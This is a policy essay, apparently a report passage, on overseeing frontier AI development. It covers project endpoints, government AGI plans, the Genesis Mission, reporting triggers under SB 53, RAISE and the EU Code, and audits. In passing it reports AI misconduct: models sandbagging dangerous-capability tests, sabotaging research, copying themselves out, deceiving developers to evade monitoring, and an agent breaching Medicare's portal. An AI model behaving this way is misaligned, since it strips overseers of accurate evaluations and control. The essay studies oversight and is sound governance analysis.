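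In July Secretary of Agriculture Brooke Rollins announced a reorganization that would move much of USDA's Washington staff to five regional hubs and, over several years, close out the department's presence at the Beltsville Agricultural Research Center in Maryland, the largest ARS site. ARS would also abolish its area offices, which help decide what happens to a project whose plan fails review twice. In December Rollins issued a memorandum setting research priorities for the whole department, with farm profits first.

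USDA argued that the reorganization would save money and bring its staff closer to farmers, and Beltsville's old buildings did need expensive repairs. An elected government is also entitled to change what public research is for. But USDA announced the move without first asking a scientific panel which research it would interrupt, and invited public comments only afterward. Senators from both parties complained that nobody had consulted them. The department had some warning that it could lose staff, because when it moved its grant-making agency and its economists to Kansas City in 2019, most of the employees it told to relocate left instead.

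Reviews of individual plans continued, and a March notice in the Federal Register (2026) described outside scientists reviewing ARS projects on a five-year cycle. Those panels judge whether a plan is sound, but a project with a sound plan can still lose its laboratory or half its team the following year.

The Hatch Act's formula gives the state stations more protection from this kind of change than ARS has. The secretary can move ARS employees, but cannot change each state's share without a new law. That protection also makes it hard to move money away from a weak station. ARS managers can redirect research quickly, but must accept whatever the secretary decides between reviews. The reviews happen on a fixed schedule, so a decision to leave the agency's largest research center does not trigger one.

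## Whether frontier AI development has an endpoint

According to one simple argument, project oversight cannot work for frontier AI because it needs a result that someone can specify in advance. Frontier AI development has no such result, since each model leads to the next. By this reasoning, baselines, decision gates and breach rules do not fit, and governments should treat frontier AI development as a standing program from the start.

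The first premise is true of baselines. Nobody can say that a bridge is 40% built without a plan for the finished bridge. But a decision gate needs only a next step that somebody can describe and refuse. The Pentagon's software pathway has a gate between planning and execution, although its programs may never end. A breach rule needs a forecast, but the forecast can cover just the next step. Without an endpoint, an overseer loses the measure of overall progress and the automatic stop, but can keep the gates.

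The second premise is true of the field as a whole, almost by definition, because some model will always be at the frontier. But an overseer has to deal with something smaller, such as a training run, a model version, a company's whole research effort or a government project, and some of these do have endpoints.

### Training runs and model versions

A training run is bounded because the company decides beforehand roughly how much computation to use, and the run ends when that computation is done. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that the most capable systems took months to train, and that only a few companies could manage such runs, once or twice a year. Belfield suggested that regulators might eventually approve each run in advance, as they do with rocket launches.

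A company could easily give an overseer a baseline for the cost and schedule of a training run. But the company is paying, so an overrun is mainly its own problem. The public has more reason to care what the finished model will be able to do, and Belfield notes that people often learn this only after training or even after release. Performance is therefore the most important part of the baseline and the hardest to fill in.

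The equipment also outlasts the training run. Belfield estimated that a frontier run in 2024 cost $10 million to $100 million, counting only the run's share of the hardware, and that building the chip cluster cost around ten times as much. A company that has spent that much will not leave the cluster idle when the run ends. Tunnel builders can take their machines to another customer, but an AI developer's obvious next use for its cluster is training another model.

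A model version is harder to classify because building it is a bounded project, while using it is open-ended unless the company sets a retirement date. A particle accelerator has the same split between construction and operation. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests checkpoints before training, after the main stage of training, before internal deployment, and whenever developers want to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Training starts once, but a company can keep expanding a model's permissions, and so repeat the last checkpoint, for as long as it uses the model.

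Updates make the boundary even less clear. If a company retrains a released model to use new tools and gives it a slightly higher version number, an overseer has to decide whether the original approval still covers it. The F-35 program kept its Block 4 upgrade under the old baseline for years, and an AI developer would have similar reasons to describe a new model as an update.

### A company's research effort

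The leading companies do have a stated goal. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. This is close to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). If a company ended its research once it reached that goal, the research would be a very long bounded project.

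Frontier AI developers have little reason to stop. Apollo could end because few people wanted more Moon landings, but a company with a model that could do most intellectual work would have eager customers. The model could also help build a better one. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that because AI could help improve AI in this way, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". On that reasoning, the company would have more to gain from continuing after it reached AGI than before.

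A frontier company's research effort is therefore a standing program made up of bounded training runs. Gates on each run can catch a dangerous model, but they give an overseer no occasion to ask whether the company should build another model, as was also true of the navy's destroyers.

### Four plans for a government project

A government project could be bounded or standing, depending on its charter. Four plans from 2024 and 2025 involve a US-led project, and they differ a good deal in how clearly they describe an end.

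In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI before China. The commission did not design an oversight body or say what should happen to the program after it succeeded.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but describes how to make such a project safer. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal authority to decide whether each major step was safe enough to take. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies, and compares it to the F-35 program, but admits that the program is notorious for overruns.

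The fourth plan is the only one under way. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Energy Department to speed up science with AI. The order compares the Mission to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition".

| Plan | What would count as finished | Who would oversee it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's program | The United States acquires AGI | Not specified | Not specified |
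| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Safe AGI, or a decision that it is not feasible | A board with powers from Congress, plus auditors | Peaceful use of the American lead, or diplomacy |
| Belfield's partnership | Each model, but there is no last one | Mainly the US government, with scrutiny by Congress and the courts | A larger cluster and another model |
| Genesis Mission | Doubled scientific productivity within a decade | The Energy Department and the White House; Congress through funding | Not specified |

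Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most thought to the endpoint, arguing that leaders would need to plan from the beginning for what follows AGI because a plan that stops at "crossing the AGI finish-line first" is not enough. They would need a way to use their advantage without resorting to violence, taking away other countries' sovereignty or provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

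The project could also end in failure, an unusual provision in a government charter. Its leaders would be expected to give up the race if evidence showed that nobody could build AGI safely. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely in any case, because researchers do not yet know how to make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Giving up would be a demanding requirement for a project whose sponsors would probably have created it to win. NASA and the Pentagon have seldom stopped a flagship project even when the only obstacle was money.

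Barnett and Scher describe a more aggressive version, in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide. They consider this unacceptably dangerous. It would also be very hard to end, because controlling what everyone else builds is a continuing task. Any project meant to stay ahead has the same difficulty.

### Belfield's partnership and the next cluster

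Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot. The participating countries would order the next generation of chips, build a cluster and train one frontier model. If they judged the pilot a success, they would pay for a bigger cluster and train another model. Belfield expected such a decision every one to two years and compared the sequence to the successively larger accelerators built at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

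This is a standing program with good gates. Nobody has to commit the whole sum at the start, and if the participants do nothing, there is no next cluster. It resembles renewable consent, but has the advantage that the decision comes when a new cluster is due rather than on an arbitrary date.

The gates would probably weaken as the partnership grew. In a later phase, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it, so private developers would have to join or work on smaller models. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate power. It would also leave dissatisfied participants with no other frontier developer to turn to. The military services similarly lacked an alternative when they accepted F-35s with some combat functions disabled.

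Belfield expects the US government to make these decisions after notifying or consulting its allies, who could withdraw if they disagreed. Belfield ranks the allied partnership above a private or purely national project on safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis order starts with one-time deadlines, like a bounded project, and then sets recurring duties, like a standing program. It gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify available computing resources, and 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge. The secretary also updates the list and reports to the president every year, and the order has no end date.

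*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis had 26. The list of challenges has since grown to 33, according to the Energy Department's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the Mission's first year, which also counts 297 research projects at 369 institutions. In an annual update, officials can drop challenges that have been met, but they can also keep adding new ones indefinitely.

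The Mission's overall aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. That could serve as an endpoint if someone first chose a measure of productivity and recorded its starting level, but the order does neither. Some individual challenges have much clearer goals, such as halving the time it takes to deliver nuclear reactors and cutting their operating costs by more than 50%. IFP wants the department to choose a few goals of this kind and Congress to insist on measurable outcomes before adding money.

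Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, calls it "a decade-long endeavor" (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Congress has not accepted that timescale as a reason to fund it. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and in November a draft Senate bill proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis-related work. Temporary funding at the previous year's level runs until December 11.

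Congress has this leverage because an executive order cannot create new funding or legal authority, as *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) explains. The leverage has limits. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) notes reports that Gil's office was diverting other research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputes. Companies have also promised $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing resources, over five times the Senate figure. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia among the contributors. These contributions are not cash and cannot pay salaries, but a funding deadline is less of a threat to a program with another source of support.

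Genesis is not a Manhattan Project for frontier AI, despite the comparison in the order. It trains specialized scientific models but relies heavily on private companies for general-purpose AI. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. The Senate's figure for Genesis is less than a two-hundredth of that.

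### Is general intelligence a deliverable?

Chessen and Martell object to the idea of acquiring AGI as the United States acquired the bomb. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, useful in many fields, rather than a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence gives its owner a decisive advantage. In their view, a country benefits from AGI by applying it widely, and that work has no completion date.

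AGI also lacks an agreed definition. Hastings-Woodhouse defines it as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, while Barnett and Scher describe the companies' goal as covering only most cognitive tasks. A model that proved difficult theorems but failed at some ordinary office work could meet the second definition and not the first. The Manhattan Project's scientists faced no such ambiguity in July 1945, because they could see whether the bomb had exploded.

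If experts were still arguing about whether a project had reached AGI, its managers could continue for years under the original charter. The conversion to a standing program would look more like Block 4 than like the Atomic Energy Act.

Chessen and Martell would model a national effort on Apollo instead, because it was public and civilian. Their program would spread AI through the economy, teach people to use it, fund safety research, collect data and expand energy production. Apollo was easy to end because Kennedy had promised a moon landing by a certain date. Chessen and Martell's program might be good policy, but it has no comparable endpoint, because nobody can say when a country has finished spreading AI.

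### Secrecy and trust

The other main objection is to secrecy. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret, militarized and centralized project would confirm people's suspicions about AI. They cite nuclear power, which they say lost public trust because people associated it with weapons and feared radiation, even though it caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years. The example is suggestive, but high construction costs also held back nuclear power.

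*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found further reasons for doubt. One study concluded that secrecy can damage an organization's own deliberations and the trust countries need to cooperate. Another noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, and inferred that secrecy would not keep rivals far enough behind to leave much time for safety work.

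These are good arguments against keeping a project secret, but they don't rule out the project itself. The government can protect a model from theft and still publish the project's budget, leaders and schedule. It already does something similar with Sentinel, whose design includes military secrets but whose cost overruns are public. Belfield thinks the expense of a frontier partnership would force a public debate in several countries.

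### Ending a project by capability, date or budget

Defenders of a government project can reply that it does not need a definition of AGI to have an endpoint. Its charter could require it to end when it achieves a narrower capability, reaches a set date or spends a set budget.

A capability target can be quite precise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, up from its predecessor's 2%, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. By September 2026 the best models had reached 94%, by the writer Benjamin Todd's count. A project set up in early 2025 to reach 90% would have finished in under two years, with little room for dispute, but it would have shown only that a model was good at mathematics. A narrower target is easier to verify but provides less evidence about whether the model is generally capable, or safe.

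A capability could also be a ceiling that the project must not pass without fresh approval. Enforcing the ceiling depends on accurate tests, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that some models may deliberately do badly on them. The project could then pass its ceiling without anyone noticing.

An end date needs no test, but it may fall halfway through a training run, and the history of sunset clauses suggests that legislators would often extend it. A budget, whether in dollars or computation, is also easy to check, but it limits developers less as they find more efficient methods. If a charter allows a fixed amount of computation and efficiency doubles every year, then after three years the same amount would produce what once took eight times as much.

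The most practical charter would probably combine all three limits and end the project at whichever came first, so that its managers would need a new law to continue. But other companies and countries, which the charter wouldn't cover, would keep building models, and their progress would be the best argument for renewing the project.

Only a general halt would end the series of models. Barnett and Scher favor an international moratorium, which would last, possibly for decades, until researchers were justifiably confident that they could resume development without risking catastrophe. They admit it would be difficult to put in place.

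### How far historical comparisons help

The nuclear comparison does not hold for the endpoint, but Hatz argues that comparing two technologies can be useful even when they differ greatly. A comparison can supply concepts, warn against methods that failed, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. For example, because AI development lacks such an endpoint, legislators should not expect a moment like Hiroshima to prompt them to write a new law.

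In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, found no perfect match, and concluded that the best model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear-style governance could suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If AI turned out to be dangerous but cheap, genetic engineering would be a better guide.

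Frontier training met the conditions about cost and equipment in 2024. Belfield noted that many steps in making advanced chips each had only one to three companies worldwide doing them, while the nuclear goods under international export controls each had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. That makes large training runs relatively easy to find and count, but it helps an overseer much less with a finished model, which a thief or a licensed user can copy.

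### What private ownership changes

Congress cut the funding request for Genesis without having to prove that anything was wrong with it. It cannot do the same to a private AI developer, because the developer does not need an appropriation. IFP notes that industry spends far more on computing than the federal government can. The government can stop buying a company's products, but that would affect the company only as much as losing any other large customer.

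Investors who fund one of a private developer's clusters can refuse to fund the next, much as a legislature can refuse to renew an army's funding. But investors mainly want to know whether the next model will make a profit. Belfield points out that companies also face strong pressure to release models quickly and do not bear all the risks they create. An investor might reasonably fund a model that is worth the risk for the company but not for everyone else.

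The government also has no operating contract that it could open to bids, as it had at Los Alamos. To get the same power over a frontier developer, it would first have to buy or seize the company. Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely, because buying at the market price could cost trillions of dollars and seizure would meet fierce legal and political opposition.

Control over chips is the closest substitute for control over public funding. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of those of a supplier's other customers, to claim so much computing power that no one else could train a frontier model. Whether the law allows this is contested. Even if it does, control over new chips would not by itself affect the chips a company already has, just as Congress cannot easily stop a military operation that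 it has funded four years ahead.

A government that owns or funds a project also gets information it would otherwise have to demand. An agency that wants money for a new project has to describe it first, whereas a private developer can begin a training run without asking anyone outside the company. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments had learned of new frontier models only through public announcements, unless a company chose to tell them earlier.

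## When AI developers must report: release, calendar or threshold

A government that neither owns nor funds a frontier AI company can still require it to report on its models. Their usefulness to officials depends partly on the **review trigger**, which is the event, date or threshold that makes a report due. Depending on the trigger, officials may learn about a dangerous model soon after the company's staff start using it, on the day customers get it, or only after it has caused harm.

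Lawmakers can choose among four triggers or combine them.

| Trigger | A report is due when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The company makes a model available to outsiders | Internal use before release, and models the company never releases |
| Calendar | A set period has passed | Changes between one report and the next |
| Capability threshold | A model can do something specified in advance | Dangers nobody specified, and abilities that tests fail to find |
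| Incident | Something has gone wrong | Risks that have not yet caused an incident, and incidents nobody notices |

A fixed date, such as the end of a quarter, is the hardest reporting trigger for a company to avoid because the company can't control when it arrives. By contrast, the company decides when to release a model and usually runs the tests that would show the model had crossed a threshold.

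Capability thresholds are attractive because they tie the report to the danger. A rule might require a report as soon as a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. But the company learns this only by testing a trained model, and by then its staff may already be using it. A model may also deliberately do badly on the test. Lawmakers sometimes use computing power as a stand-in for capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company can easily check that number, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

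### The case against waiting for release

Release is a convenient trigger for reporting because companies already test a model before releasing it and publish a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Adding requirements to the card is easier than creating a new process. Release is also public, so a regulator can tell when a report is missing.

Some safety researchers nevertheless think it is a mistake to tie reports to releases. Companies are usually in a hurry to release a model, and the process is already complicated. If a report can hold up the release, staff will finish it on time even if they have to do it badly. Safety researchers may also spend the last weeks before a release on paperwork that they could have done more carefully a month later.

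The researchers also argue that most of the risk probably comes from internal deployment, which starts before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can be more dangerous inside the company because the model may have access to the code, computers and security controls that the company uses to build its next one. Staff also sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards. A model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, and an employee could misuse or steal it. By the time a report is due at release, the company has run these risks for weeks or months. Reporting only at release may also give people the false impression that a model is harmless until customers can use it.

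Finally, a release trigger never covers a model that stays inside the company. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. In April 2026 Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Extra duties on release would give companies another reason to keep their best models internal.

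These are good reasons not to rely on release alone. But the pressure to release a model, which makes release reports rushed, also pushes the company to write them, since it cannot lawfully release the model without one. A late quarterly report does not delay a release, so the regulator has to pursue the company for it.

### A quarterly report and the safety buffer

The critics would prefer a report every quarter or, failing that, within about a month of each release. The quarterly report would also cover some unreleased models. For example, it could include any model that is clearly more capable than the company's released ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. To limit the burden, lawmakers could apply the requirement only above a certain level of capability and let the company wait a few months before disclosing details that would reveal a coming product.

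For now, the critics reject requiring the report before internal deployment begins, because this would make the rush worse. The start of internal deployment is also hard to define, because researchers may start using a model while they are still training it. Companies would resist having to describe products they had not announced.

A quarterly report will therefore sometimes arrive after a model has begun to create risk. Until then, the regulator must treat the last report, on an earlier model, as evidence about the present one. That is reasonable only if AI progress is fairly slow and continuous, and if the company's safeguards are already strong enough for any model it has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

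Suppose a company's safeguards are adequate for the models it expects to build in the next six months, and then progress becomes three times as fast. The company will reach those models in two months, so it can outgrow its safeguards before the next quarterly report. The reporting interval would have to shrink as progress sped up, but an interval fixed by law cannot shrink unless someone has the power to change it.

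Delaney and colleagues propose both scheduled reports and reports triggered by events. Their scheme applies to any internal system that is riskier than everything the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes its behavior harder to predict. The company would write a safety case, a structured argument that its use of the system is acceptably safe. If a new model, a change or a serious incident undermined that argument, the company would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. It would also report every quarter, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

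The 14 days are a sensible compromise. The regulator hears about a new model early in its internal use, but reporting does not stop anyone from starting work, so there is less pressure to rush the report.

### A model used internally for 42 days

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 and gave it to a small group of cybersecurity partners. If that counts as its release, a report triggered by release would have come 42 days after staff got the early version.

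A quarterly report comes at most 91 days after staff start using a model. If staff are equally likely to start on any day of the quarter, the average wait is about 45 days. For a model like this one, a quarterly report on its own would come slightly later on average than a release report.

A law can require both. The quarterly report then comes first if the quarter ends within 42 days of the start, which has a probability of 42/91, or 46%. The average gain from adding a quarterly report to a release report is

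42² / (2 × 91) ≈ 10 days

The gain depends heavily on how long the company keeps a model to itself.

| Internal use before release | Chance that the quarterly report comes first | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 23% | 2 days |
| 42 days | 46% | 10 days |
| 180 days | 100% | More than 4 months |
| Never released | 100% | No release report ever comes |

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. Delaney and colleagues say these periods have since become shorter, though their length is often unknown. When a model is released soon after internal use begins, a calendar trigger adds little to a release trigger. It is mainly useful for models the company keeps internal for months or never releases, which a release trigger covers late or not at all.

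The 14-day rule would have produced a report on Mythos Preview by March 10, four weeks before the announcement.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought most of its text into line with California's law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027.

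The EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A company can show that it complies by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and companies that do not sign must show it another way. Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these models.

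| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release | Published before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | Same | Full report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market |
| Calendar report | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Same, but the state office must agree to another schedule | Updated report at least every six months on the company's most capable marketed models |
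| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Review of the company's safety framework | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |

In both states, the calendar duty applies to "large frontier developers". California defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the computing threshold and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York.

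Both laws require reports every three months by default, but they differ in who can change that schedule. A Californian developer can set another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing. A six-month schedule would double the average wait for a report on a new model to about 91 days. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a developer can only request another schedule, so the New York office can insist on three months.

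The wording might also leave out models that a company has not assessed, because the company must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Each company must also publish a safety framework that covers how it reviews the risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) also uses "extensively", and neither law defines the word.

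Under the EU Code, a company need not send its six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will go on the market in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A company that releases a new model every few months might therefore rarely send an update just because six months have passed. But the Code also requires an update whenever the company has reason to believe that its earlier argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because it has given the model new tools. If the company deliberately changes a model on the market, it must finish the update before customers get the new version.

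The Code also requires companies to give officials forecasts. Each report must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. The company's framework must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built. These forecasts are the closest thing in the three regimes to a performance baseline, and later reports will show how accurate they were.

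The penalties are modest. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must register in New York by January 1, and in November the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state duties may not last, because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

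### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

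SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Its incident rule covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control or theft of a model if someone is hurt. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A breach with minor effects would not normally meet any of these tests.

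The EU Code has a lower reporting threshold. A signatory must report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that its model was involved. Officials could still dispute whether this breach was serious. Even if it was, the report would go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities under EU law. None of these regimes requires a developer to tell a foreign government that one of its models has broken into a public system.

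In all three regimes, incident deadlines also start only when the company notices something, so an incident that nobody detects has no deadline. Under New York's rule, the strictest on this point, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot postpone its report by continuing to investigate.

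A periodic report could cover smaller incidents. Delaney and colleagues want companies to set a deliberately low bar and include any worrying behavior by a model in internal use, even if it did no serious damage. Under a quarterly rule, a company that discovered a breach in June would have reported it by September at the latest. The average delay under such a rule would be about 45 days. That might have been somewhat faster than what happened, but the report would still have gone to the company's own regulator and not to Australia. A government that wants to hear about breaches of its own systems needs a rule that requires companies to report to the victim too.

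### Assessments of systems that keep changing

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how well the EU rules, SB 53, RAISE and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would cover internal deployment, and finds similar gaps in all four. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal bill in September 2025.

Their most important finding is that assessments made at a single point in time suit released models better than models used inside the company. Regulators usually assume that a product changes little between versions, so they can assess it once and check it again later. Released models roughly fit this assumption because customers want stability. Inside the company, though, staff can retrain a model every day, connect it to other systems and make several variants for different jobs. A model may also move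 gradually from experiments to work the company depends on, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January. In February, staff train it further every day, give it new tools and change how they use it. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company has not had to disclose any of the changes if it considered each one too small to matter. The quarterly summary then describes the system as it was on one day, and Kwon and Casper write that such reports may work as "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

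To avoid this, the EU Code requires an update when a model changes materially, but the company decides which changes are material. SB 53 and RAISE also let each company set out in its own framework when a modified model needs a new release report.

The Pentagon's breach rule guards against a similar problem by also measuring cost growth from the original baseline. An AI rule could require companies to compare a system with the last version they fully assessed, rather than with the previous day's version. Twenty changes that each improved a test score by 2% would then count as an improvement of nearly 50%. This would work less well for AI than for costs, which can all be measured in dollars, because no single test score measures how dangerous a model is.

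The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, far more than either state gets. But its ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the developer gives access to someone outside the company, which is how the bill defines deployment. The department would also have to know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system in breach of the bill for years, undetected unless an employee spoke up. New York's registration rule partly solves this by identifying the developers, though not the models they use internally.

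Delaney and colleagues' reading of the EU rules is less settled. They argue that most models in internal use would count as placed on the market, because the company has built them into a working system for its own use. But they also say that regulators will receive detailed reports only on models placed on the market, and will mostly see only the general framework for internal ones. If the first point is right, detailed reports should be due for many internal models too. They also consider the EU's coverage of internal use less clear than the two states'.

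Kwon and Casper discuss several remedies without choosing one. A duty to report could begin when a system does work the company relies on or gets access to sensitive infrastructure, whatever the company calls it. It could also begin once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation, which is easier to verify but only loosely related to risk. Or the company could keep a continuous log of changes, tests and incidents for inspectors to examine. A log would deal most directly with systems that change every day, but the regulator would need staff who could understand it.

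SB 53's whistleblower protections partly make up for the gaps between quarterly reports, because an employee can raise a problem at any time. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must send monthly updates on its response to anyone who reports one. The law also protects staff who go to the state attorney general or federal authorities. The protection covers only people whose job includes handling the risk of serious incidents.

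### What companies report by choice

Some developers publish more than these laws require. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve. Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, includes a capability threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage. That month the company also published a risk report, named after the month rather than a model. One of the dangers it covers is that AI systems might sabotage the company's work from inside.

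Besides reporting on a schedule, Anthropic has published separate risk reports on particular models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In the Mythos report, it disclosed that it had accidentally trained the model on the basis of its written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic was unsure how much the mistake had affected the model. A regulator would want to know about such a mistake, but it is not an incident under SB 53, and no capability threshold would reveal it.

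Before letting staff use Mythos Preview, Anthropic also ran a 24-hour review that included checks for whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Critics feared that tying reviews to the start of internal deployment would lead to rushed work, and one day is short. But the review is still more than any of the laws clearly requires at that point.

Outside reviewers have examined some of these reports. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites two reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. One covered a pilot report on sabotage from the summer of 2025, and the other covered the section on automated research in the February 2026 report. METR published the second review on May 8, more than two months after the report. By then Anthropic had put Mythos Preview into internal use and announced it. Outside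 review makes a report more credible, but a review published that late mostly checks the company's reasoning about earlier models.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that can withstand malicious insiders and misaligned models as well as outside attackers. The company has also published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehavior. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes protections for high-stakes internal deployments where a model might undermine human control. These documents explain how the companies intend to handle internal risks, but a framework is no substitute for a dated report on the models staff now use.

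Voluntary reports can be more detailed than a confidential summary, and anyone can read them. But the company chooses what to include and can stop publishing them. When it passed SB 53, the California Legislature found that developers were not all reporting consistently or in enough detail, and gave this as a reason for making some reports mandatory.

### Auditing the company instead of the model

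Another proposal is to oversee the organization that builds the models rather than each model. The company would write policies on when it tests models, and on what results it discloses and when. Auditors would judge whether those policies were adequate for the risks and open enough, and would check that staff followed them. This suits systems that change every day, because the policies change much less often. Anthropic has had its management system audited against an international standard, but that standard does not cover the most serious risks.

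Auditors would still have to confirm that the policies catch problems, as they do when the Department of Energy relies on its laboratories' own monitoring systems. A company could follow a sensible testing policy and still miss a dangerous ability, so someone would also have to test some models directly.

The EU Code already includes a limited version of this audit. At least every 12 months, a signatory must assess for itself whether its safety framework is adequate and list any cases in which it did not follow the framework. The company must also keep records of its key decisions about risk and give them to the AI Office on request. Those records could show how it decided that a change was too small to report. Under SB 53 and RAISE, the states receive only the company's summary, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking it independently.

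The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Code itself will be reviewed at least every two years, after which companies can decide whether to sign the new version. They can also withdraw their signatures at any time.

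## Who must act for AI development to continue

California, New York and the EU require companies to file reports, but these reports do not oblige a company to stop anything. Whether work stops depends partly on the **default**, or what happens if the responsible authority does nothing. A weapons program in critical breach ends unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it, and British military law lapses unless Parliament renews it. But a federal program that gets a bad review continues if nobody follows it up.

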